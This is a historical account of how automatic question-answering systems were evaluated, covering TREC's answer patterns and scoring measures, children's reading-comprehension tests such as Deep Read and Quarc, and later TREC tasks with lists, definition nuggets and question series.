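Answers have no identifiers that a program could compare. Given the same question, one system may return "Agra", another "in Agra, India", and another half a sentence about the tomb at Agra. NIST's *Question Answering Collections* explains that different systems very rarely return exactly the same string, and that a program can't easily tell whether the differences matter.

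As a partial solution, Voorhees and Tice offered answer patterns, templates that let a program accept any matching response. A pattern for the Taj Mahal question might match any response that contains "Agra". They produced 338 patterns for the 198 questions, about 1.7 per question.

A mistake in one entry made a fair test of the patterns possible. A stray sorting command in a joint system from the National Research Council of Canada and the University of Ottawa had put the wrong question numbers on its responses. The team reported that this had reduced a score of 0.52 to nearly 0. Once the numbers were corrected, the responses made a fair test because they came from a real system that had played no part in the official results. They scored 0.432 when judged by people and 0.467 when judged with the patterns.

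An error of 0.035 would be small compared with the 0.2 gap between Lasso and AT&T's short-answer system, but it would matter for most of the improvements a team makes from one month to the next. The patterns accepted too many answers here partly because they match only words, and a passage can contain "Agra" without locating the Taj Mahal there.

Researchers used the patterns to score new systems anyway, and published the results. Lin (2005), in *Evaluation of Resources for Question Answering Evaluation*, examined how far off those scores might be, using the TREC tests of 2002 and 2003. By then a system gave one exact answer per question and named a supporting document. NIST published the patterns with a list of documents known to contain each answer, and researchers usually reported two scores. The strict score required a matching string from a document on the list, while the lenient score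 required only a matching string. People generally assumed that the true score lay between the two.

Lin had a person search the collection by hand and answer the first 100 questions from 2002. Apart from differences of opinion, the score should have been close to 1, but the strict score was 0.53. The lists of supporting documents averaged fewer than four per question and often omitted a good document that the person had found. They were short because they contained only documents that the competing systems had found. Many of those systems had also searched in the same way, since some teams used the ranked documents that NIST supplied.

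For each system in turn, Lin then removed from the lists whatever that team alone had contributed and rescored the system as if it had never entered. The best system of 2003 fell from 0.649 to 0.446, and from first place to seventh. Someone who built an equally good system a year later and scored it with NIST's files would have concluded that it was mediocre. Justin Zobel had run the same kind of experiment on TREC's document-search collections and found that scores barely changed.

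Comparing two new systems with each other was also unreliable. For each possible pair of 2002 systems, Lin removed both systems' contributions, and 230 of the 2,211 pairs changed order. The official scores in one of those pairs had differed by 0.254.

The lenient score, by contrast, can be too high because it counts a correct string even when the document doesn't support it. One of Lin's examples is "Who was the first black heavyweight champion?" The answer is Jack Johnson, but the document says only that Joe Louis was the first African-American heavyweight since Johnson to be allowed near the title. The string matches, but a reader would not learn the answer from the document. Some systems found answers on the web and then looked for a TREC document to support them. Lin's own system of this type could not find a supporting document for about a quarter of its correct strings, so ignoring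 the document could inflate a score by as much as a third.

Lin did not test the 1999 and 2000 collections, and these measurements do not apply to them exactly. Systems in those years returned up to five responses per question, so the assessors saw more of the possible answers. But the problem has the same cause, since the patterns come from answers that somebody has already found.

Lin suggested working backwards from the answer to find every document that supports it. For the question about which volcano destroyed Pompeii, only 28 documents in the later TREC collection mentioned both Pompeii and Vesuvius, and a person could read them all. The method is impractical for "What country is Berlin located in?", because too many documents mention both Berlin and Germany for a person to read. It can also miss indirect evidence. An article dated Thursday, January 20, 1994 mentioned that Friday was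 the 70th anniversary of Lenin's death, which is enough to work out the date he died, but a search for "Lenin" and "1924" would not find the article.

### TREC-9 and questions from real users

Voorhees and Tice found no serious flaws in how NIST ran the 1999 track, but recommended bringing the task closer to what users actually do. The main change for TREC-9, in 2000, was to the questions. NIST took some from a log of questions that people had put to Encarta, Microsoft's encyclopedia, and derived others from the query log of Excite, a web search engine. Assessors looked for answers in the documents only afterwards, so a question's wording no longer came from the text that answered it. According to NIST's *TREC-9 QA Data* (2002), assessors also reworded some questions without changing their meaning, which let researchers see whether a system depended on the phrasing.

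The test grew to 693 questions, of which NIST scored 682, and the document collection became larger and consisted entirely of news. Responses were still limited to 50 or 250 bytes. Assessors now had a third verdict, "unsupported", for a correct answer that its document did not back up. The strict score counted these responses as wrong, and the lenient score counted them as right.

The new questions were often short and vague. Prager's examples include "Who was Picasso?", "Where does dew come from?" and "What does caliente mean (in English)?" The standard pipeline handles the first badly because it searches for a person's name whenever a question starts with "who", but this user already has the name and wants to know why the person is famous. A University of Montreal team reported that its system had trouble with short definition questions, which the team thought users were most likely to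 ask.

Search was harder as well. NIST gave every team the text of the 50 documents that a standard search engine ranked highest for each question. According to NIST's *TREC-9 Track Specifics*, none of the 50 contained an answer for 130 questions, so a team that relied on those documents could not find answers to nearly a fifth of the questions.

Falcon, from the same Southern Methodist University group as Lasso, answered about 65 percent of the questions, and the next best systems about 42 percent, again counting a correct answer anywhere in the top five (NIST's *Proceedings*, 2000). Falcon combined several kinds of language processing with abductive reasoning, which roughly means working out what one would have to assume for a passage to justify an answer, and preferring answers that need few assumptions. A step like this partly provides the check that the Jerry Brown system lacked.

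The best systems had answered about 70 percent in 1999. Voorhees (2001), in *The TREC Question Answering Track*, nevertheless describes the 2000 result as a very significant improvement because the questions were much harder. Her assessment is plausible, but the two years used different questions and documents, so it depends on a judgement of how much harder the 2000 questions were. The size of Falcon's lead over its competitors on the same questions is firmer evidence that its methods were better.

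CL Research's results suggest that progress on one set of questions was hard to carry over to the next. After the 1999 test, the company fixed many of its system's failures, and its score for sentence-length responses to the TREC-8 questions rose from 0.281 to 0.803. Its official sentence-length score on the new TREC-9 questions was 0.296. The company thought the official judging was too harsh and estimated its true score at 0.485, still far below its score on the questions it had already studied.

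## Children's reading tests as an alternative, 1999–2001

MITRE, which entered its system Qanda in the first TREC track, was also working on a much smaller test in 1999. Its researchers bought a set of reading exercises for schoolchildren and wrote a program, Deep Read, to answer the questions.

Hirschman, Light and colleagues (1999) argued in *Deep Read* that school tests were "found" test material, because publishers had already written the stories, questions and answer keys. Children had also taken the tests, and comparing a program's score with a child's is easier to understand than precision or recall. Publishers write for different ages, so researchers could move to a harder test once their programs had mastered an easier one. Hirschman and colleagues thought a program with more knowledge of language and the world would quickly reach primary-school level and "graduate" to practical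 uses within a few years.

In practice they did not use the human scores. The paper compares Deep Read with random guessing, not with children.

### How Deep Read chose a sentence

The exercises came from Remedia Publications and were written for American grades three to six. Each was a short story in the style of a news report, with five questions asking who, what, when, where and why. MITRE used about 60 stories for development and held out 60 for testing, with 300 questions in total in the test set.

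Deep Read answered each question by picking a sentence from the story rather than writing its own answer. It treated the question and each sentence as sets of words, ignoring their order, and chose the sentence that shared the most words with the question. The number of shared words is called word overlap.

One story tells how the Library of Congress burned down in 1814 and how people rebuilt it. The first question is "Who gave books to the new library?", and the answer is in a sentence about Thomas Jefferson, who helped the library restart "by giving it 6,457 of his books". The library appears there only as "it", so "books" is the one word the sentence shares with the question, and it scores 1. A later sentence about the people who took care of the books in ancient libraries scores 3, because it contains "who", "the" and "books". Plain counting gets this question wrong, and Deep Read's extra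 steps put it right:

1. Stemming reduces words to their roots. "Gave" and "giving" both become "give", and Jefferson's sentence now scores 2.
2. A name-finding program marks people, places and times. Deep Read adds the symbol PERSON to any "who" question and to any sentence that names a person, which brings the score to 3, level with several other sentences.
3. A filter ranks sentences that contain the right type above all those that do not. Only Jefferson's sentence names a person, so it comes first.

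Another step replaced "he" or "she" with the nearest person named earlier. "He gave books to the library" would then become a usable answer.

A MITRE annotator marked which sentences answered each question, and a program earned a point for choosing one of them. The results on the 300 test questions were:

| Version of Deep Read | Correct sentences | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Word overlap alone | 84 | 28% |
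| With stemming and automatic name-finding | 97 | 32% |
| Best fully automatic version, with pronouns | 100 | 33% |
| With names marked by hand, the filter and pronouns | 107 | 36% |

Choosing a sentence at random would be right 4 or 5 percent of the time, since a story has about 20 sentences. Counting words accounted for most of the improvement from there to 36 percent, and all the automatic language processing together added 16 correct answers.

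No program could score 100 percent, because 11 percent of the questions had no single sentence that answered them. For example, answering "What is the name of our national library?" takes two sentences from the story, one saying that the Library of Congress was built for all the people and a later one saying that "it was our national library".

"Why" questions were the hardest, with accuracy of about 20 percent. A sentence that answers a "who" or "when" question usually also describes the event in the question, so the two share words. The reason for an event often appears in a separate sentence that uses different words.

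### Quarc and the class projects

Ellen Riloff and Michael Thelen at the University of Utah wrote separate rules for each type of question. Their program, Quarc, described in *A Rule-based Question Answering System for Reading Comprehension Tests*, scored every sentence and returned the one with the most points. A sentence received 6 points for a verb it shared with the question and 3 for any other shared word. For a "where" question, it received 6 more if it contained a known place and 4 if it contained a preposition such as "near". For a question like "What is the name of the creek?", a sentence containing "Pigeon Creek" received 20 points. Riloff and Thelen chose these values by intuition and wrote that they were "not well justified".

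Quarc found the right sentence for 40 percent of the 300 questions, with nothing marked by hand. It scored 55 percent on "when", 47 on "where", 41 on "who", and 28 on both "what" and "why". Its word matching alone scored 27 percent, so here the rules contributed a good deal. MITRE had made both a human answer key and an automatic one, which accepted the sentence containing most of the publisher's answer words, and had found that scores from the two keys rose and fell together. But Quarc's score on "when" questions was 55 percent by the human key and only 28 percent by the automatic one.

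Quarc's "why" rules used the observation that the reason often comes just before or after the sentence that best matches the question. The matching sentence and the one before it each got 3 points, and the one after it got 4. Students at Brown University used a more detailed version of this idea. In *Reading Comprehension Programs in a Statistical-Language-Processing Class*, Charniak, Altun and colleagues give the question "Why did Wang once get upset?", for which the best match is "This upset Wang." Quarc's position points alone would favor the next sentence. If the match begins with "this" or "that", the Brown rule takes the sentence before it, which here says that Wang's art teacher didn't like her paintings.

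The best Brown program scored 41 percent. But the students found that a score could change by several points depending on how a program broke ties or whether it treated "Library" and "library" as the same word. The gap between 36 and 41 percent is about 15 questions, so the ranking of these systems is weak evidence of which was better.

Attempts to learn the rules from examples had mixed results. At Purdue University, another class trained several kinds of classifier on the development stories, and the best scored 14 percent (Wang, Auer and colleagues, *A Question Answering System Developed as a Project in a Natural Language Processing Course*). Each question has one right sentence and about 18 wrong ones, and many features that marked right answers were also common in wrong ones. For example, most sentences mention a person, whether or not they answer a "who" question. However, Ng, Teo and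 Kwan in Singapore reported a learned system competitive with the hand-written ones on the same stories (*A Machine Learning Approach to Answering Questions for Reading Comprehension Tests*).

### The Seattle workshop and its dissenters

Quarc and the two class projects were described in three of the five papers at a workshop in Seattle on 4 May 2000, held with the joint ANLP/NAACL conference on language processing. The workshop's proceedings, *Reading Comprehension Tests as Evaluation for Computer-Based Language Understanding Systems* (Association for Computational Linguistics, 2000), list Ellen Voorhees of TREC on the programme committee. The organisers asked whether such tests were too hard for the technology of the time, or so easy that simple hacks could score well without any understanding.

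Schwitter, Mollá and colleagues at the University of Zurich replied in *Answer Extraction Towards better Evaluations of NLP Systems* that the tests were far too hard, and that hacks would win for that reason. They went through the organisers' sample story, about maple syrup, question by question. The answer to "When is sap collected?" is "February and March", but according to the story these are only the best months to collect it, so a reader has to assume that farmers do what is best. "Where does the maple sap come from?" is no simpler, because the story explains where maple *syrup* comes from and, separately, that sugar maple trees make sap.

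They are right about how much a full explanation of these answers requires, but a program that counts words needs none of it. After stemming, the sentence about the best time to collect sap shares three words with the first question ("is", "collect" and "sap"), more than any other sentence in the story, so Deep Read's simplest method would choose it. This supports the Zurich group's prediction that simple hacks would "almost certainly" beat linguistically interesting methods.

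They proposed instead to take questions from real users of technical manuals and search the manuals for sentences that state the answer outright. They cited LILOG, an IBM project in Germany, as a warning against attempting anything more ambitious. After about 65 person-years of work, it could answer questions about a few texts of about a page each, on a subject such as city guides.

### The CBC stories

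MITRE also built a larger collection from news stories on a Canadian Broadcasting Corporation website for children. It had 259 stories and 2,296 questions. The stories averaged 450 words and were harder than Remedia's but much easier than newspaper text. MITRE made the collection freely available.

These stories came without questions, so two MITRE employees, one of whom had written reading exams professionally, wrote 8 to 12 questions and an answer key for each story. This weakened the original case for using school tests, since the material was no longer ready-made and came without children's scores.

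A careful comparison of the CBC stories with TREC grew out of a summer workshop at Johns Hopkins University in 2000. In *Analyses for elucidating current question answering technology*, Light, Mann and colleagues (2001) measured what individual methods, rather than complete systems, could achieve on each test.

For 50 TREC-8 questions, they first went through the documents in which assessors had accepted an answer and counted every passage that gave it. They did the same for 219 CBC questions.

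| | TREC-8 collection | CBC story |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of times the answer appears | 7 | 1.25 |
| Median | 3 | 1 |
| Questions whose answer appears exactly once | 26% | 80% |
| Most for any question | 67 | 6 |

On average, about 27 percent of the TREC-8 systems correctly answered a question whose answer appeared once, and about 50 percent correctly answered one whose answer appeared seven times. The answer to "What does the Peugeot company manufacture?" appeared 67 times, and 80 percent of the systems got it right.

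The size of the effect is uncertain because the count covered only documents in which some system had already found the answer. More systems find answers to easy questions, and in more documents, so part of the relationship may exist because easiness raises the count. The difference between the two tests is more certain, since a short story has little room to repeat an answer. Later TREC teams deliberately used repetition by looking for answers on the web.

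### What word overlap can and cannot do

Light and colleagues then ranked sentences by word overlap alone. For TREC-8, they used the ten best documents AT&T's search engine found for each question. The top sentence was correct for 35 percent of the TREC-8 questions and 58 percent of the CBC questions, against random baselines of less than 0.25 percent and 4 percent. The CBC figure is higher despite the lack of repetition, probably because the program already had the right document. The CBC figure is not comparable with Deep Read's 28 percent, because this study accepted any sentence containing at least half the main words of the answer key.

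The success of word overlap is puzzling at first, because the score alone is almost useless for judging whether a sentence is correct. In TREC-8, correct sentences most often shared two words with the question, and many incorrect sentences shared as many or more. A sentence was more likely to be wrong than right until it shared about ten words, and few sentences shared more than six. No threshold separated correct sentences from incorrect ones, and dividing the score by the length of the question did not help.

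Each sentence has to be compared with the other candidates for the same question. The correct answer to a short question may share two words with it while every other sentence shares one or none. Wrong sentences may share four words with a long question. A threshold of three shared words would reject the correct answer to the short question and accept the wrong sentences for the long one, but ranking the sentences gets the short question right.

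A program that only ranks sentences cannot detect when a story contains no answer, because some sentence always ranks first. One of the study's examples comes from a story about the Canadian basketball player Babe Belanger. The question is how much Belanger was paid to play amateur basketball, and the correct sentence is "Babe Belanger never made a cent for her skills." Apart from minor words, that sentence shares only the name with the question, so it scores 2. If the question were where Belanger was born, which none of the example's sentences states, the same sentence would again score 2 and the program would return it. TREC-8, TREC-9 and the CBC test all guaranteed an answer to every question, so none exposed this fault.

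The same example shows the limits of giving some words more weight than others, as search engines do with rare words. Brown's students gained three to six points this way on the Remedia stories, while Light and colleagues gained nothing on the CBC stories. Under any weighting, two sentences that share exactly the same words with the question get the same score, and a sentence that shares only some of the words another shares always scores lower.

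According to the study, "Babe Belanger played with the Grads from 1929 to 1937" ties with the correct sentence because each shares only the name with the question. But the study reduced words to their roots, so "played" should also match "play", and the correct sentence could then never win.

Applying this reasoning to every question gives bounds on the whole method:

| | CBC | TREC-8 |
|---|---|---|
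| Right under any weighting | 24% | 10% |
| Right with the best weighting and lucky ties | 79% | 65% |
| Impossible under any weighting | 21% | 35% |

A system that found the right sentence still had to pick out the answer if it had to return a name or a date. Light and colleagues calculated how often a system would be right if it knew the type of answer, had a correct sentence with every item of that type marked, and picked one of those items at random. The result was 59 percent on TREC-9 questions and 61 percent on CBC questions. For example, one sentence that answers which city Massachusetts General Hospital is in also names hospitals and universities elsewhere, so it contains five candidates. They concluded that systems needed to use the grammatical or semantic relations between the words. The answer-type pipeline that most TREC teams had built mostly lacked these relations.

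### Why the work faded

Charniak and colleagues concluded that children's tests were not yet a good testing ground, because parsing and pronoun resolution had added very little and, when they did help, often did so by accident. The Zurich group thought the tests would push research towards engineering tricks. These objections were serious because MITRE had proposed the tests to encourage research on language processing such as parsing and pronoun resolution.

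Work on these tests continued after 2001. *Annotating CBC4Kids* (Dalmas, Leidner and colleagues, 2004) added several layers of linguistic analysis to the CBC stories and described interest in reading tests as growing. MITRE built a successor to Deep Read that reasoned with logical rules and returned a phrase instead of a sentence. It found the right phrase nearly 35 percent of the time under strict marking and 45 percent under looser marking, according to *Reading comprehension tests for computer-based understanding evaluation* (Wellner, Ferro and colleagues, 2005). A person still had to do the work of some of its components.

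The other explanations are conjecture. TREC probably drew people away, since it offered new questions every year, official judging and a public ranking, while the reading tests had no annual competition. Hirschman and Gaizauskas describe a dramatic surge of interest in question answering after the TREC track began. The reading tests' small size may also have mattered more as the field turned to machine learning, although the Singapore result shows that 55 development stories were enough to match hand-written rules. Neither explanation explains the timing very precisely. Organised testing of this kind returned in 2011 with the first campaign to evaluate machine reading through comprehension tests. *Evaluating Machine Reading Systems through Comprehension Tests* (Peñas, Hovy and colleagues, 2012) describes that campaign.

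## Exact answers, lists and question series at TREC, 2001–2007

While work on children's reading tests declined, NIST made the TREC question-answering track harder almost every year. In 2001 it stopped guaranteeing that every question had an answer, and in 2002 it cut the number of attempts a system had at each question from five to one. It also added questions that could not be answered with a single name or date.

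### NIL responses and exact answers

The questions for the main task in 2001 came from the logs of two search services, MSNSearch and AskJeeves, according to NIST's *TREC 2001 QA Data* (2002). Some had no answer in the newspapers, and a system could now respond "NIL" to say so. Teufel (2007) writes in *An Overview of Evaluation Methods in TREC Ad Hoc Information Retrieval* that such questions made up about 10 percent of the average test.

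Systems had difficulty recognising questions with no known answer. In 2001 only five systems were right more than a quarter of the time when they responded NIL, and Teufel reports little change later. In 2004, 22 of the 230 factoid questions had no known answer. A system from the University of Wales, Bangor, recognised 19 of them, but it responded NIL about 77 times and so gave up on many questions that did have answers. The most accurate system that year responded NIL about 14 times and was right 12 times, missing the other 10 questions. The figures for both systems are calculated from the precision and recall listed in Voorhees's *Overview of the TREC 2004 Question Answering Track*.

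The next change concerned the form of the answer. In 2000 one question asked which US river people call the Big Muddy, and systems could respond with up to 50 bytes of text. Teufel reprints some of the responses, including these:

- "the Mississippi"
- "Known as Big Muddy, the Mississippi is the longest"
- "Southeast;Mississippi;Mark Twain;officials began"

All three contain the right name, but only the first is an answer that a person might give. The last is an example of "answer stuffing", in which a system strings several guesses together in case one is right. From 2002 NIST required a response to be "nothing more or less than an answer", as Voorhees wrote in *Overview of the TREC 2002 Question Answering Track*, and allowed each system only one response per question. Assessors could now mark a response "not exact" if it included extra words or left out part of the answer.

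NIST also replaced the document collection in 2002, partly because systems had begun to search the web for answers. The rules allowed this if the system cited a supporting document from the collection, but the old collection was out of date. Teufel describes a system that got no credit for correctly naming the current governor of Texas, because the documents supported only the governor of the late 1980s. (Teufel places this in 2002, but the old collection was last used in 2001.) The new collection, AQUAINT, had just over a million news articles from 1998 to 2000.

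### Rewarding systems for knowing when they were right

In 2002 NIST asked each system to sort its 500 answers, putting the one it was most confident of first. The confidence-weighted score goes down this list and, at each position, works out the share of answers so far that are correct. The score is the average of those shares:

(1/Q) × Σ (number correct in the first i answers) / i, for i = 1 to Q

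where Q is the number of questions. Suppose there are four questions and a system gets two right:

| Position | Right answers first | Right answers last |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/1 | 0/1 |
| 2 | 2/2 | 0/2 |
| 3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 4 | 2/4 | 2/4 |
| Average | 0.79 | 0.21 |

Both systems answered half the questions correctly, so they would tie on accuracy. The measure also gives credit for judging which answers are likely to be right, which helps users decide which to trust. But it depends heavily on the top of the list. With 500 questions, the first answer counts about 3,400 times as much as the last. The score also combines finding answers with judging them, so it doesn't show which of the two a system did well. In 2003 NIST switched to plain accuracy.

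The best run of 2002, from Language Computer Corporation in Texas, answered 415 of the 500 questions correctly. The second-ranked run, from the Moscow company InsightSoft, answered 271.

### Proofs, patterns and counting

Those two companies and Microsoft Research had very different ideas about how to check an answer, which the answer-type pipeline of 1999 did not do.

Language Computer Corporation, which grew out of the Southern Methodist University group behind Lasso and Falcon, built a system, later called PowerAnswer, that tried to prove its answers. It turned the question and each candidate passage into logical formulas, and a theorem prover then tried to derive the question from the passage using general rules, many of them taken from dictionary definitions in WordNet. For example, the rule that assassinating is a kind of killing let the prover match a question about who killed someone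 to a passage about who assassinated him. When a proof failed, the prover dropped some of the question's conditions, tried again and lowered the answer's score.

InsightSoft's system collected typical ways of writing down a fact and searched for text in those forms, without needing grammar or logic. For example, a program can find Mozart's year of birth in "Mozart (1756–1791)" by recognising a name followed by two years in brackets, without understanding the sentence. The method works only if somebody has written the fact in a familiar form, which is fairly likely in a million articles. In 2001 InsightSoft had the highest mean reciprocal rank in the track, 0.676, ahead of Language Computer Corporation's 0.570. Prager writes that the top systems were either solid, versatile ones that did well every year or newcomers with a completely new approach, and InsightSoft seems to fit the second description.

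Microsoft's AskMSR relied on the web's repetition instead. It worked roughly like this:

1. It rewrote the question as the beginning or end of a statement. "Where is the Taj Mahal?" might become "the Taj Mahal is". The program moved the verb to every possible position, because a nonsensical rewrite simply found nothing.
2. It sent the rewrites to a web search engine and collected the short summaries on the results page.
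3. It counted every sequence of one, two or three words in the summaries, giving more weight to those that came from a more specific rewrite.
4. It favoured sequences of the right kind, such as numbers for a "how many" question.
5. It joined overlapping sequences, so that "Charles Dickens" and "Mr Charles" became "Mr Charles Dickens".

On 500 questions from the 2000 test, the Microsoft team reported that AskMSR had a mean reciprocal rank of 0.507, with a correct answer in the top five for 61 percent. In the official 2001 test, it scored 0.347, which still placed it among the better entries even though it did almost no linguistic analysis. The two scores are not directly comparable because the 2001 questions were new and AskMSR had to find a TREC document for each answer after finding the answer elsewhere.

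The logic prover explains only part of Language Computer Corporation's 2002 result. The company reported that the prover improved the system's performance by about 30 percent, which implies that the system would have answered about 320 questions without it, still well ahead of 271. Much of its lead must have come from other parts, such as its answer types and its search. Voorhees observed in 2004 that the overall approach to factoid questions had not changed for several years. In Prager's experience, swapping in a better component usually made little difference, and how the components fitted together mattered more.

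### What intelligence analysts wanted

Some of the pressure to go beyond factoid questions came from ARDA, a small agency that funded research for the US intelligence services. In 2001 it began a programme called AQUAINT (Advanced Question Answering for Intelligence). According to Prager, the programme funded about two dozen teams in each of its three phases to work towards systems that analysts could use every day. Analysts ask about reasons, plans and motives, and the programme was meant to move research towards such questions.

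At about the same time, a committee of researchers wrote a roadmap for the field with similar aims. It described a range of users, from a casual questioner who wants one fact, through a "cub reporter" gathering background for a story, to a professional analyst checking a theory. The tests were supposed to move up this range over several years.

AQUAINT ran pilot studies on definitions, relationships and opinions, and TREC adopted several of their ideas. Progress towards the larger goal was slower. In 2006, Prager called the objectives very difficult and did not know how far anyone would get with them in the near future.

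### Lists

A list question asks for several things of one kind. The first list questions, in 2001, included the number wanted, as in "9 novels written by John Updike". NIST avoided lists that a system could copy from one document, because it wanted systems to combine information from several. From 2003, list questions no longer gave a number, so a system also had to decide when to stop.

NIST scored lists by precision and recall, counting only distinct correct answers. For "List the names of chewing gums", the known answers were 16 brands, including Stimorol and Nicorette. A system that returned 10 names, 8 of them correct and different, would have a precision of 0.8, a recall of 0.5 and an F1 of 0.62. Repeating a brand would lower its precision. Recall was measured against only the answers that the systems and the assessor had found.

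For list questions, most teams ran their factoid system and returned more of its candidates, either all those above a fixed score or all those scoring close to the top candidate. In 2004 the best system averaged 0.622 on lists and the tenth-best averaged 0.125.

### Definitions and nuggets

Questions such as "Who is Colin Powell?" and "What is mould?" are hard to mark because the right amount of detail depends on who is asking. NIST left such questions out in 2002 but brought them back in 2003, according to Teufel, because they were common in search logs. The assessors imagined the questioner as an adult who had come across the term in a newspaper and wanted to know more.

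NIST marked the answers using a method from the AQUAINT pilot, in which a good answer consists of "nuggets", or single pieces of information. Nuggets for the composer Aaron Copland include that he wrote ballets and symphonies and that he was born in Brooklyn in 1900. An assessor read all the responses, drew up a list of nuggets and labelled each one "vital" if a good answer had to include it, or "okay" if it was welcome but unnecessary. The assessor then checked which nuggets each response contained, ignoring differences in wording.

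The score combines recall and precision:

- **Recall** is the share of vital nuggets in the response. Okay nuggets don't count.
- **Precision** depends on length, since assessors could not list every idea in a response consistently. A response may use 100 characters, not counting spaces, for each nugget it contains, whether vital or okay. Beyond that allowance, precision is 1 − (length − allowance)/length.
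- **The final score** is an F measure that favours recall. In 2003 recall counted five times as much as precision, and from 2004 three times as much, which gives F = 10 × precision × recall / (9 × precision + recall).

*Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) Question Answering Tasks and Evaluation Methods* (Dang, 2007) lists eight nuggets about John William King's murder conviction, three of them vital. Suppose a 500-character response contains one vital and two okay nuggets. Its recall is 1/3, its allowance is 300 characters and its precision is 1 − 200/500 = 0.6, so its score is 2/(5.4 + 0.33) = 0.35. A response with all five okay nuggets and no vital ones would score zero.

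The list shows how arbitrary the distinction between vital and okay nuggets could be. One vital nugget was that Governor Bush took no position on a proposed hate-crimes law, while King's death sentence was only okay. Hildebrandt, Katz and Lin (2004), in *Answering Definition Questions Using Multiple Knowledge Sources*, found a similar case for the company Bausch & Lomb, where the assessor had marked the number of employees and the revenue as vital but not the location of the headquarters.

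Their team at MIT had entered the 2003 test, and their paper shows more serious problems with the scores. The team submitted the same definition answers three times and got 0.309, 0.282 and 0.282. On the question about Alger Hiss, one submission scored 0.671 and the other two scored zero. Voorhees calculated that with 50 questions, two systems had to differ by about 0.1 for 95 percent confidence that one was better. Few pairs of systems differed by that much.

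The weight on recall also rewarded long answers. BBN, the company that had built LUNAR, entered the best system, which scored 0.555. It also reported a baseline that returned up to 1,000 sentences mentioning the subject, with some of the repetition removed. The baseline scored 0.493, higher than any other team's system, while the median score was 0.192. Answers from BBN's best system averaged 2,059 characters, and those from MIT's averaged 620. When Hildebrandt and colleagues gave precision and recall equal weight, the difference between the two systems' scores almost disappeared. They argued that no weighting is correct for everyone, since a student writing a term paper wants more information than someone reading on a small screen.

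The MIT system searched the whole collection in advance for phrases such as "steel magnate Andrew Carnegie" and stored the descriptions they gave of each person or thing. It had a simpler weakness in how it identified the subject of a question. It took the last run of capitalised words, so for "Who is Akbar the Great?" it looked up "Great".

*Will pyramids built of nuggets topple over?* (Lin and Demner-Fushman, 2006) proposes a way to make the vital and okay labels less arbitrary. Several assessors label the same nuggets, and each nugget's weight is the share of them who called it vital, scaled so that the top nugget has a weight of 1. If six of nine judgements were "vital" for the top nugget and three were for another, the second nugget would have a weight of 0.5 instead of counting for nothing. Recall is calculated with these weights, so a response can get some credit for minor facts.

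NIST made this "nugget pyramid" official in 2007, using nine sets of labels from eight assessors (one assessor labelled everything twice). In Dang's comparison, the old and new scores correlated at 0.987 for systems' averages and 0.870 for individual questions, so the pyramid affected the score for a single question more than the ranking of systems. It could not add a nugget that the first assessor had left out, because everybody labelled the same list. *Initial Nugget Evaluation Results for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2024) describes a later version of the method in which language models write and match the nuggets.

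### Question series, events and blogs

NIST introduced question series in 2004 partly because the 2003 definition scores had a large error, which could be reduced only by asking more definition questions. It grouped the questions around 65 subjects, which it called targets. The series on Franz Kafka included questions about where and when he was born, his ethnic background and the books he wrote. The last item in every series was "Other", which meant "tell me other interesting things about this target". It replaced the definition question, and systems got no credit for repeating earlier answers.

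The series also tested whether systems could use context, since a question like "When was he born?" makes sense only after a mention of, say, Kafka. A 2001 attempt to test this had failed. Teufel reports that the results depended on whether a system could handle the particular type of question, and that doing well on early questions in a sequence did not predict doing well on later ones. In 2004 many teams just added the target's name to each question or replaced every pronoun with it. This usually worked because most pronouns referred to the target, though replacing pronouns did not help with a question that called Nirvana "the band".

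Voorhees calls a series a limited abstraction of a dialogue. A real user would mention earlier answers in later questions, but the TREC series avoided this. NIST also edited the assessors' questions heavily, mostly because the documents did not contain the answers, so the series do not accurately represent what the assessors wanted to know.

In 2005, NIST added events as targets, so the correct answer could depend on when the event happened. If the target was France's victory in the football World Cup and the question asked who coached the French team, the answer was Aimé Jacquet, the coach in 1998. From 2006, assessors distinguished between "locally correct" answers, which the document cited by the system supported, and "globally correct" ones, which no better answer elsewhere in the collection contradicted. A question in the present tense needed the most recent answer, and only globally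 correct answers counted.

Some answers required a little arithmetic or common sense. In one of Dang's examples, a system had to work out the year of Barry Manilow's birth from a June 1999 birthday list that gave his age as 53. In another, it had to use an article's mention of "eleven whites and one black" to determine how many members of the King jury were not white.

In 2007 NIST added blogs to the newswire to see whether systems could cope with untidy writing and unreliable sources. Dang, Kelly and Lin acknowledge in *Overview of the TREC 2007 Question Answering Track* that this was a weak test. Only 15 percent of the factoid questions had answers that appeared only in the blogs. The assessors still asked for facts, which newspapers report, and they trusted the newspapers more when the two disagreed.

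### A wide gap between the best and the rest

The factoid scores of the leading teams were far apart. This table gives the accuracy of each team's best run:

| Rank | 2004 | 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.770 | 0.706 |
| 2 | 0.643 | 0.494 |
| 3 | 0.626 | 0.289 |
| 10 | 0.213 | 0.206 |

Language Computer Corporation came first in 2004 and second in 2007, behind Lymba, a company that had split off from it. Dang and colleagues report that the best scores generally fell each year after 2004 but rose in 2007, even though the documents then included blogs. The decline doesn't show that the best systems got worse, because the questions and documents changed.

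The typical system was much weaker than the winners. For 212 of the 230 factoid questions in 2004, at least half of the runs gave a wrong answer. Systems that did well on factoid questions also did not necessarily do well on other types. In 2007 Lymba led on lists, with 0.479, but Fudan University had the best score on "Other" questions, with 0.329 against Lymba's 0.281. Lymba recognised none of the 16 factoid questions that had no answer.

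### Live interaction with assessors

A separate task in 2006 and 2007 used the kind of question that had been of interest in AQUAINT. Each question combined a template, such as "What evidence is there for transport of [drugs] from [Mexico] to [the U.S.]?", with a few sentences on what the analyst wanted to know. Teams submitted answers, interacted with an assessor and then submitted improved answers. In 2006 the interaction took place through web forms that teams sent to NIST in advance. The teams wanted richer interaction, so in 2007 the assessors used each team's live system over the web for five minutes per question.

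The results were disappointing. In six of the 12 pairs of answers, the one given after the interaction scored lower than the one given before it. The largest gain, from 0.062 to 0.374, came from a team whose first submission had suffered from an indexing fault. The assessors felt rushed, and at least two teams had network trouble.

The design was also flawed because an assessor had to research each question beforehand, to make sure that the documents could answer it, and so already knew much of what the system was supposed to help a user discover. Dang and colleagues concluded that assessors who had done this research could not realistically play a naive user. NIST could not solve this problem within its way of running evaluations, and decided against another interactive task.

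### The end of the track

The plan for 2008 dropped factoid questions too. The organisers wanted questions that suited blogs, which meant questions about opinions, such as why people like a television host. They thought factoid questions a poor fit for this, and that after nine years it was time to retire them anyway. They did not suggest that systems had solved the problem, and the tenth-best team answered only a fifth of the questions.

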